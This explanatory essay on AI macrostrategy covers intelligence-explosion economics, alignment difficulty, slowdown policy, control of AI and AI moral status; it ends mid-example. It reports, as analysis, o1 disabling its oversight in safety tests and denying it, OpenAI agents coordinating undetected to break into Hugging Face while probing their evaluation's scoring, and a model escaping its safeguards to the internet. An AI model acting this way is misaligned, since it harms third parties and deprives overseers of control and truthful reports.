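# The most important open questions about the long-run direction of AI, and why no one person can answer them

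## What big-picture questions about AI development are

Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future, and so of which large aims people should pursue now. Its questions about artificial intelligence (AI) include whether companies should develop the most capable systems more slowly, who should control those systems, and what kind of future people should try to reach with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the field at Oxford, where he led the Future of Humanity Institute. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the word "macrostrategy" came into use only in the institute's later years and has never become standard. The work still has no single agreed name, according to *Macrostrategy research*, Qureshi's (2026) review for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Macrostrategy overlaps heavily with what academics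 have called global priorities research, the attempt to identify the world's most pressing problems.

### Final aims, subgoals and means

A final aim is the standard by which someone judges how well the future has gone. A subgoal is a large change in the world that they pursue because they expect it to serve the aim. The means are the laws, treaties, research projects and company policies that might bring about the subgoal. Bostrom (2014) uses much the same structure in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, where he holds an evaluation standard fixed and looks for the high-level subgoals that serve it.

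Someone whose final aim is a long and flourishing future for humanity might adopt the subgoal of slowing frontier development (building the most capable AI systems of the day). She thinks researchers cannot yet reliably achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. She also thinks extra time would let them learn how, so a delay would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). She might try to slow development through a legal cap on the computing power used to train a model, a treaty between governments, or a waiting period that a company imposes on itself.

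Bostrom argues that people need middle-level goals as signposts. "Maximise expected value" is a fine aim, but it gives almost no help to someone deciding on a particular bill or grant proposal. "Increase the number of people in this room" has the opposite problem, because anyone can tell whether an act achieves it but not whether achieving it makes the world better. With a good subgoal, people can tell whether an act advances it and have strong reasons to think that advancing it is good. "Slow frontier development" meets the first condition, since outsiders can often observe delayed training runs and release dates. It is harder to judge its sign, Bostrom's word for whether the world would be better with more or less of something. His own guess in 2014, which he called very tentative, was that AI should probably arrive a little later than it would by default.

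A question is macrostrategic when its answer would change a subgoal, not just the means of achieving it. If our advocate of slowing learned that developers could dodge a cap on computing power by spreading a training run over many small data centres, she would look for a better law but still want to slow development. If she learned instead that alignment researchers make progress only by studying the newest systems, so that a year's delay would add almost no safety, she would lose her main reason for slowing.

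Changing the final aim can also change the subgoals. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a strong reason to want new medicines soon. Bostrom started a 2003 paper from an aim that also counts the vast number of lives a spacefaring civilisation might hold. As Sandberg summarises the argument, this aim favours care over speed, even though every year of delay wastes resources, because a delay would lose only a tiny part of that future while a catastrophe would lose all of it.

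A question's subject matter does not settle which level it belongs to. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection appears to be about means. But if it holds for every ban that would work, anyone who slows AI by law also brings about another outcome she probably dreads, which puts the subgoal of slowing AI in doubt. If it holds only for bans that cover small training runs, she can settle for a looser ban and keep her subgoal.

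The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (November 2026), recommends deciding first whether you would ideally want a pause and only then how to bring one about. Bostrom likewise proposes deciding whether a subgoal is good or bad before asking how much anyone can do about it. This order seems sensible because people easily slide from "that would be hard" to "that would be bad". But the final judgment also has to account for the downsides of the means, which are the subject of Hodak's objection.

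The levels also depend on each other in the opposite direction. The essay *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* argues that the best ways of helping with AI do far more good than the typical one, so choosing well among them requires some model of the whole situation. The strength of this argument depends on how much the options differ in impact, which is hard to measure for work whose results may be decades away. Still, a funder who says she has no view on the big picture and simply backs good projects is probably relying on a view she hasn't examined.

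### The best strategy and the reasonable strategy

"Nobody knows the right strategy for AI" can refer to either the best strategy or the reasonable one. The best strategy is the one that would turn out best given all the facts, including those nobody knows. The reasonable strategy is the one that makes most sense given what people know when they choose. Most of the uncertainty in macrostrategy is about the best strategy, but people have to choose the reasonable one.

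Bostrom compares judging humanity's position to playing chess. An ideal player would trace every line of play to the end of the game and pick the move that wins. The number of lines grows far too fast for that, so real players and chess programs calculate some way ahead and then score the resulting position. They use a rough formula based on factors such as the pieces left, their freedom to move and the safety of the king. The highest-scoring move can be the right one to play even if it isn't the best available. As a rough formula for humanity's position, Bostrom suggests maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. He presents this as a rule of thumb with known exceptions.

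The chess analogy makes macrostrategy look better grounded than it is, because chess players got their formulas from the experience of a great many finished games. Bostrom himself points out that billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have received plenty of feedback, whereas nobody has experience of steering a civilisation over the very long run.

Credence and expected value make the difference between the strategies exact. A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The made-up numbers in the example below give the chance, in per cent, that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe under three policies. "Slowing helps" means that researchers use the extra time well, and "slowing backfires" means that less careful developers take the lead.

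| Policy | If slowing helps | If slowing backfires | Expected value at a credence of 0.6 that slowing helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down now | 95 | 70 | 85 |
| Keep the present pace | 70 | 95 | 80 |
| Keep the pace, but build the ability to slow later | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The first expected value, for example, is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85. The policy in the bottom row has the highest expected value, although it is not the best policy in either world. Somebody who chooses it knows that another policy would do better but can't tell which. It is still the right choice if her credence that slowing helps is between 0.2 and 0.8. Slowing down now is better above that range, and keeping the present pace is better below it. Two people with credences of 0.3 and 0.7 would therefore disagree about whether slowing helps but should still support the same policy.

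So people can be deeply uncertain about which strategy is best and still decide what to do. But the reasonable strategy depends on the table's entries as well as on the credences. If both 90s were 80, perhaps because the ability to slow down later tends to decay before anyone uses it, slowing down now would score highest at a credence of 0.6, with 85. People who accept the method can disagree about every figure in it. The method also leaves out outcomes that nobody thought to put in a column, and crucial considerations, which are arguments or facts that reverse a large strategic conclusion instead of adjusting it.

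### The people who study these questions

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. For a while it had only three salaried researchers besides him, and they spent part of their time on marginal topics to satisfy funders. AI became a main subject from about 2011, after a chapter Bostrom was writing for a book on existential risk grew too long for it. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the risks of very capable AI to a wide audience. The institute reached about 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic.

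The institute then shrank, as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there, blames a slow suffocation by bureaucracy. He says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account, though the funder and the university had already approved it. He also says his version of events is not unbiased. The Faculty had not made its reasons public when the philosophy news site Daily Nous covered the closure in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times only that the decision followed a regular review of research structures and that the institute had made an important contribution to an emerging field.

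Oxford's second centre for this kind of work was the Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied unresolved questions about how to do the most good, and tried to make those questions respectable in ordinary academic departments. It closed at the end of July 2025, within sixteen months of the first centre's closure.

The closest successor, Forethought, works outside the university. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started it in mid-2024, and its founding statement, *Forethought*, names FHI as an inspiration. The group concentrates on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* features a paper central to the group's work, in which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that such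 a period could pack a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing a rapid series of decisions that are hard to undo. Much of the group's agenda depends on this forecast. Forethought's *About us* lists 13 staff, nine of them in research posts. Other groups do some similar work. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI development might go, ACS Research studies how people might gradually lose influence to AI systems, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has its own strategic research programme.

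80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI. It gives no count to support this estimate, but the order of magnitude is plausible. The group it calls the clearest example of an organisation doing this research has nine researchers, and 80,000 Hours warns that staff at many of the others can't always work on it full time.

80,000 Hours encourages suitable people to enter the field, which makes its list of the field's weaknesses more credible. There are few jobs. The results are abstract and seldom suggest an immediate policy, so researchers may struggle to influence decision-makers. Some of the work might be better left until later, when there will be more evidence and perhaps better AI tools for the hardest reasoning. Progress is also difficult because there is little historical precedent. The systems and political conditions that researchers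 theorise about often do not exist yet, so it is hard to check conclusions against reality.

The difficulty of checking claims is arguably the most serious of these weaknesses. 80,000 Hours answers doubts about the field's progress by pointing to its influence. It says that, partly because of macrostrategy research, people now work on a wider range of AI risks than misalignment alone, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has taken up the welfare of AI systems. But influence is poor evidence of accuracy, and a field that persuades governments before anyone can test its claims can do great harm. The review's footnotes give an example. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted imminent global famine, and the forecast was badly wrong. Governments still acted on the fear of overpopulation. Many Indian states made water, ration cards and medical care conditional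 on sterilisation, and China introduced its one-child policy.

In late 2026 companies and legislators began to act on these questions without waiting for answers. AI systems had started to contribute to the research that produces their successors, and if that loop tightens, people will have less time to deliberate. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. On the same day OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had paused much of its own training in September after a model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, justified the limits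 by appealing to a final aim, that people must stay in control of the future, in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). A week earlier, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, expected humanity's choices over the next year to matter greatly, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence outright. Anthropic had therefore chosen a means of slowing down while others were still arguing over that subgoal. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026) returns to the final aim, contending that most AI companies know people do not want to hand the future over to AI systems, and have no better plan.

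## The main open questions and the decisions that depend on them

Several researchers have published lists of the questions that people steering AI most need to answer. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed eleven in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). He had money to give away but few well-targeted ways to spend it on AI risk, so he looked for questions where even a well-argued best guess would be enough for funders to act on. The questions cover alignment, strategy and "takeoff dynamics", the field's term for how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One is what result in alignment research would deserve a $1 billion prize. He guessed that fewer than 20 people across all organisations worked full-time on questions like these.

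In *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson looked for questions answerable with data, such as whether non-binding standards have lowered accident rates in other industries. They chose the questions Barnard thought most useful at the margin, and drew on other people's lists to get closer to a consensus. They acknowledge that neither had held a post in AI governance. Their ten topics include computer chips, company rules, China and information security, but they barely cover how difficult alignment is.

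Newer lists tend to start from a forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes as its premise that the default course probably ends in catastrophe, and sorts its questions under four scenarios: an internationally agreed halt, a US national project, light regulation much like today's, and a stand-off in which countries sabotage each other's AI work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes very fast progress and lists the resulting challenges, including AI takeover, concentrated power, values locked in for good, and digital minds. Forethought has also listed questions that people can't leave until later.

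Each of the six questions below appears in some form on at least two of these lists. The lists overlap most on speed and control. Their gaps mostly come from how people chose the questions. Someone who insists on good data will have little to say about what future to aim for, while starting from an intelligence explosion means assuming an answer that others dispute.

### Will AI research speed itself up enough for an intelligence explosion?

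Governments have to decide whether to build ways of monitoring and slowing automated AI research before they know whether they will need them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges them to start now. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper calls for auditors inside the leading companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI does, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow. If no intelligence explosion is coming, governments could postpone most of this and regulate new capabilities as they appear.

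The case for an explosion starts with how easy software is to copy. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, according to GovAI's summary of the paper. These automated researchers would build better successors, which would do better research in turn. The first step seems to be under way. By Anthropic's figures, its systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

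More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries tend to come first. Economists measure this effect with a number usually called *r*, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. If AI systems did all the research, doubling efficiency would let the same chips do about twice as much research, which would then yield *r* further doublings of efficiency. The gains would grow with each round if *r* were above 1 and shrink if it were below 1.

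Dong Jing's (董静) Chinese news report, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, says that Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates of *r*, the returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on past data from three areas of AI research. If research were fully automated and those returns held up, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, with developers making a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Both also signed the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, so their earlier argument is not independent support for it.

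Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, without more human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The first quantity is *r*, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They estimated the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more point on the index would have to make a company's research about 15% more productive.

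To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, so the loop speeds up research but isn't yet self-sustaining.

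The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated it, which would make the true product even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models are probably worth more per point than the early ones. Changing *r*, a disputed historical estimate, is also enough to reverse the result. With *r* at 1.9, the top of the range in the Hinton paper, the threshold drops to about 8%, below the 9% estimate.

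The two papers disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Cunningham and colleagues calculate what happens with today's mix of people and AI, while the Hinton paper's most dramatic figures are for full automation. Two of the economists said in a July note for the evaluation group METR (2026) they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

Sceptics mostly point to bottlenecks. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs. Even AIs that did research tirelessly would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, so progress would come in a spurt and then stop.

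Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a mathematical limit on the self-improvement loop. Suppose the first round of improvement takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half, and so on. Infinitely many rounds would fit into a year, and capability would grow towards infinity. But this can't happen if each round takes at least a month, perhaps because training takes that long. Growth could still be alarmingly fast, even faster than exponential. The more sceptical essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction and repeated work will keep progress closer to a straight line, although it still expects destabilising social change within a few years.

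Forecasts of when all this might happen differ widely. According to the title of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the explosion looks likely to come "in 2027 after all". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

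The groups were dating different events. The institute's definition requires AI to beat top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than automating AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a world in which AI improves very quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, and slowly at everything else. In that world, forecasts of an explosion in 2027 and general intelligence much later could both be correct. But a powerful explosion seems unlikely to leave AI unable to do other office work for twenty years, so most of the gap is probably real disagreement.

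Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. A company could also give a stronger model to randomly chosen teams and measure how much more they get done. In 2026, Anthropic published some internal figures in *When AI builds itself*, which said "We are not there yet" about fully autonomous self-improvement.

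### How hard is alignment, and would failure show in time?

Karnofsky's list explains why funders' strategy depends on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, they should spend heavily on persuading people to coordinate and be cautious. If it is fairly easy, they might do more good by helping careful companies or countries get ahead. These strategies conflict because helping one developer speed up puts pressure on its rivals to do the same.

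Optimists expect developers to find problems in weak AI systems and fix them before building strong ones. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk. His change of mind is stronger evidence than another warning from a lifelong pessimist, though it is still one person's judgment.

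Pessimists worry mainly because training rewards what looks good to evaluators. As long as people can check the work, what looks good is mostly what is good. Once a system is far more capable than its evaluators, it may earn more reward by deceiving them. Tests can't easily distinguish a system that shares its developers' aims from one that behaves well only when someone is watching, because both can give the same answers. And no one can safely rehearse the case that matters most, in which a system could actually take control.

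There is already some evidence of deception. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of essays by six Council on Foreign Relations fellows, including McGuire and Duffy, reports that OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight in safety tests and nearly always denied it when confronted. Researchers had designed the tests to provoke such behaviour, so they are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would do it.

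In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This incident is more revealing because nobody had set up the evaluation to provoke an attack on an outside company. The agents coordinated undetected through message boards, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from each other, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, and they seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

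The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. People noticed it and nothing irreversible happened, which supports the hopeful view that failures will show in time. But the first public report came from the victim, Hugging Face, on 16 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to trace the attack to its own agents. A week's delay might be short enough when agents are trying to get a better score, but it would be far too long if a system were trying to copy itself out of reach.

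Karnofsky asks which experiments would change informed people's minds about how difficult alignment is. One candidate is to train a model with a hidden aim and see whether an independent team can discover what it is. Pessimists should worry less if such teams keep succeeding as models grow stronger, while optimists would lose their main argument if the teams start to fail. Karnofsky suggests paying forecasters to predict the results of experiments that nobody can run yet.

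### Should frontier development slow down, and who should slow it?

Companies have to decide whether to hold back training runs, and governments have to decide whether to require them to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers at these companies who think they can't safely slow the race alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. Pachocki wrote that year that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd."

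Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fuller proposal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists its three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate on its pace, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The first step is the easiest, since a company can host evaluators without slowing its training.

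Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied three days later that the industry had no need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to a model Meta had held back on its own. A company that finds a fault in its own model can indeed delay it at once, without waiting for its rivals to agree. But delaying a launch only prevents harm that would follow the release. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during an evaluation, and a research loop could speed up inside a company that had released nothing.

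The US government opposes any slowdown in AI development. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He and six technology companies then signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

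The best argument for the government's position is competition with China. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, credited export controls on chips with helping US companies gain a seven-month lead over Chinese ones. If American companies slow down alone, they may lose that lead to developers who take less care. Investors might also move money to American companies that are less cautious. Insurance Journal reports that investors are putting large sums into start-ups devoted solely to self-improving AI, including $650 million into one called Recursive Superintelligence.

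Barnard and Robertson break the China argument into questions that researchers can check: how likely a Chinese company is to reach transformative AI first, what safety measures it would take, and how quickly it would catch up if an American company got there first. Someone who says "we can't slow down because of China" needs answers to all three. If Chinese companies mainly follow the American frontier, an American delay would slow them too, and the argument would be much weaker. McGuire's colleague Jessica Brandt doubts that there is one race to win. She compares the competition to a decathlon because the countries compete in several fields at once, and she says the result is never final.

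The history of treaties also bears on whether coordination can work. Barnard and Robertson suggest studying why the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals worked so well and what the Paris climate accord has achieved without enforcement, though Barnard doubts that agreements on AI will matter much. Michael Horowitz, another of the fellows, predicted at the start of 2026 that large binding agreements were unlikely that year because of the Trump administration's approach to the world.

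The year's most useful evidence may come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's self-imposed pauses. If the pauses let their safety teams fix problems they would otherwise have missed, and rivals did not use the time to pull ahead, the case for slowing down becomes much stronger. The companies know what their teams fixed, and outsiders can observe whether rivals pulled ahead, so it would be a waste not to study the pauses.

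### How widely should people spread control of advanced AI?

Several decisions depend on this question, including whether companies publish their models for anyone to run, whether governments merge their efforts into one project, and whom the law puts in charge of it. Who builds the systems, who may use them and who has a say over them are separate matters, though people often treat these decisions as one choice between concentrating power and spreading it. A single international project could have one builder but give fifty countries a say through its board, whereas ten builders in an open market could each answer only to their owner.

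McGuire leans towards tighter control. He thinks the US could lead a global framework to stop certain extremely advanced capabilities from spreading, as countries have tried to do with nuclear weapons. The main reason for tighter control is the risk of misuse. If a model can design a pandemic or attack a power grid, every additional user might use it that way, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. Safety rules would also be easier to agree on if fewer groups were building AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours joint control of AI by countries, through infrastructure that lets them restrict dangerous work everywhere and eventually halt it.

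Chan and colleagues, as InfoCom summarises them, worry about the opposite danger, that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage for one company or state and weaken the institutions that normally keep power in check. They also think the mere prospect of such an advantage could start an international conflict. Cunningham and colleagues add that fast technological change might give political elites a brief surge of real power, which they could use to capture institutions. If the elites kept control of those institutions, even a brief surge could have lasting effects.

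People who want tight control of AI worry more about terrorists, reckless start-ups and hostile states, while those who want to spread control worry more about a president or chief executive whom nobody can remove. Evidence that a lone user could do great damage with a strong model would support tight control, and evidence that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do would support spreading it.

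Nuclear history is less helpful than it looks. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, but Barnard and Robertson are unsure how much of this is due to the non-proliferation treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted the weapons and never joined it. American and Soviet promises to protect their allies may have done more to limit the weapons' spread.

Meanwhile, AI companies are themselves settling part of the question of who gets access to powerful models. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because of its cybersecurity skills, and Insurance Journal says Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public for similar reasons. Both decisions seem sensible on safety grounds, but they also mean that two private companies chose who would get some of the strongest hacking tools in existence.

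### What should people aim for beyond survival?

Karnofsky complains that the major AI companies want to do the right thing with transformative AI but can say very little about what that would be. A company that aligned a very capable system would have to decide what to do with it. Funders face a more immediate version of this question when they choose between lowering the risk of catastrophe and improving the futures in which humanity survives.

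William MacAskill argues for giving the second aim much more weight in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives are on average 25% as good as the best achievable one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.25, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain twelve times as large.

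These figures are invented, and other figures reverse the result. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, and expects survivors to achieve 90% of what is possible, should care far more about survival. So the argument depends on how far a future without catastrophe would fall short of the best possible one. MacAskill thinks it would fall very far short. People might build a rich and peaceful world that still rests on some great moral mistake, as prosperous societies did when they kept slaves.

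Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", nicknamed Maxipok, supports the other side. Extinction is permanent, whereas people who survive with their options open can correct their mistakes later. Forethought has published essays called *Against Maxipok* and *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, and the second title captures much of the dispute. There is little point in trying to shape later generations' values today if they will reach much the same values whatever people do now, or if nothing people choose now will last.

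Researchers can study how long choices last. Barnard and Robertson praise Freitas-Groff's work estimating how long policies persist once governments adopt them. Such studies can't show how long a value would last if AI systems enforced it, but they give a starting point. Questions about values are harder. Karnofsky suggests looking for a ranking of outcomes that people with different ethics could all benefit from acting on, much as traders with different tastes can both gain from an exchange.

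The 2026 debate has produced more arguments than data. Forethought's *Follow our research* lists a July 2026 podcast episode with Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein called "Liberalism Forever". One answer to the question is to keep a liberal society, in which people go on choosing their own aims. This appeals to people who distrust detailed plans for the future, but someone must still decide which freedoms can never change and who counts as a citizen.

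### Do AI systems have interests that count morally?

If some AI systems can suffer, or have other interests that matter morally, developers may be wronging them by training, copying and deleting them. Lawmakers would have to decide what protection to give them. The answer could also change the final aim, because software is easy to copy and digital minds might one day vastly outnumber people. Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised this problem in a paper that Barnard and Robertson recommend.

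Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a mind. Functionalists think it depends on how a system processes information, so silicon could in principle do as well as brain tissue. The philosopher John Searle argued that consciousness depends on the biology of brains, and that simulating a brain on a computer doesn't produce experiences, just as simulating a storm doesn't make the computer wet. On his view, a perfect digital copy of a person would feel nothing. A functionalist might still doubt that today's models feel anything, because the models may lack the right kind of processing.

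A chatbot's own testimony is poor evidence about whether it is conscious. Developers train it on enormous amounts of human writing, so it can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, and they can just as easily train it to deny having feelings. Researchers would learn more by looking inside a model for the processes that leading theories link to consciousness, though this would only help people who already accept one of those theories.

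Lawmakers have acted under this kind of uncertainty before. The UK extended its animal sentience law to octopuses after accepting that they were sentient, and Barnard and Robertson suggest this decision as a case study for digital minds. Octopuses are an easier case because they share a distant ancestor with people, have nerves that respond to injury, and were not trained to imitate human speech.

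People who ignore real suffering in AI systems could cause it on an enormous scale, while people who grant rights to systems without interests could make dangerous models much harder to shut down. Kat Duffy, another of the fellows, predicted that "model welfare" would dominate discussion in 2026 as artificial general intelligence had in 2025. She expects courts and legislatures to face the related question of whether AI agents should be "legal actors" with duties or "legal persons" with rights. They can decide this without a theory of consciousness, since American law already counts companies as persons even though nobody thinks companies feel pain.

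A seventh question is which decisions people may leave to AI systems. It becomes more pressing as those systems take over more of the research that produces their successors. Forethought discussed it in a September 2026 podcast episode, "Should We Hand Off the Most Important Decisions to AI?"

### How the case for slowing down depends on the other questions

People who argue about slowing down AI often do so because they disagree about alignment or about how AI progress will unfold. The table shows what seems sensible under different views on each.

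| | Alignment is fairly easy | Alignment is very hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stays gradual | Keep going, and help careful developers stay ahead | Prepare to slow down, and do so when tests show trouble |
| Progress speeds itself up | Slow down mainly to stop one actor gaining decisive power | Slow down before AI takes over the research, together with rivals |

A self-sustaining acceleration would require people to act earlier. If progress stays gradual, governments can wait for clearer evidence and lose little. If research becomes ten times faster, a parliament that takes seven months to pass a law will face almost six years' worth of progress at today's pace by the time it votes. It would have to pass the law before the acceleration starts, when the evidence that it will happen is weakest.

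An acceleration also makes it more dangerous to slow down alone. With gradual progress, a leader with a seven-month lead can spend several of those months on safety and still be ahead. But if the first to automate research quickly leaves everyone else behind, a careful leader that stops just before automating it may give a less careful rival a decisive advantage. Expecting an acceleration therefore makes a joint slowdown look more urgent, but it also makes slowing down alone look more reckless. Amodei and McGuire could agree about how fast AI will move and still draw opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether it's possible to get rivals to slow down too.

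How much a delay would help depends on how hard alignment is. The case for a moderate slowdown is strongest when alignment is hard but researchers can still make progress on it, because if they can use an extra year to make a system safe, the delay could be worth losing some of a lead. If alignment is easy, they don't need the year. If it's so hard that a year makes no difference, a short pause would achieve little and only a very long halt would help.

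A slowdown is less likely to hold when control of AI is spread among more developers. If each frontier developer independently had a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, three developers would all keep to it 73% of the time, but ten would all do so only 35% of the time. Governments that want to be able to slow AI down therefore have a reason to keep the number of developers small. But a body strong enough to stop every large training run in the world would hold a great deal of power, and someone who fears a permanent tyranny more than a misaligned AI system could reasonably prefer to accept the risks of a race.

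## Measuring the importance of a question

The questions above all concern topics with enormous stakes, but not every question about those topics is important. Suppose a minister will vote for a cap on training runs whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% or 50%, because she thinks the cap is justified at either figure. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the two figures differ by more than three billion expected deaths. Yet learning which one is right wouldn't change her vote, so the answer has no value for that decision.

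The answer could matter a lot to her in other decisions, such as setting the budget for safety research. A colleague who would support the cap at 50% but oppose it at 5% badly needs the answer before the same vote. A question's importance therefore depends on who is asking, what they can do and what they already believe. Decision theorists measure it as value of information, which is how much better someone can expect their decision to be if they learn the answer first.

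### What a perfect answer is worth

The simplest case is an answer that is certain to be right. Its value is

E[max over acts of U] − max over acts of E[U]

U is how good the outcome is, and E is an average over the possible answers, weighted by the person's credences. The second term is the value she can expect if she chooses now, which is the highest average value of any act. The first term is the value she can expect if she learns the true answer before choosing. She finds the best act for each possible answer, then averages their values over the answers, because she doesn't yet know which answer she will learn.

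The difference is never negative, since she can ignore what she learns. It is zero when the same action is best whatever the answer, as with the minister's vote.

Here are made-up values for an adviser who has to choose between two policies without knowing whether alignment is hard or easy.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 40 | 90 |
| Slow | 70 | 75 |

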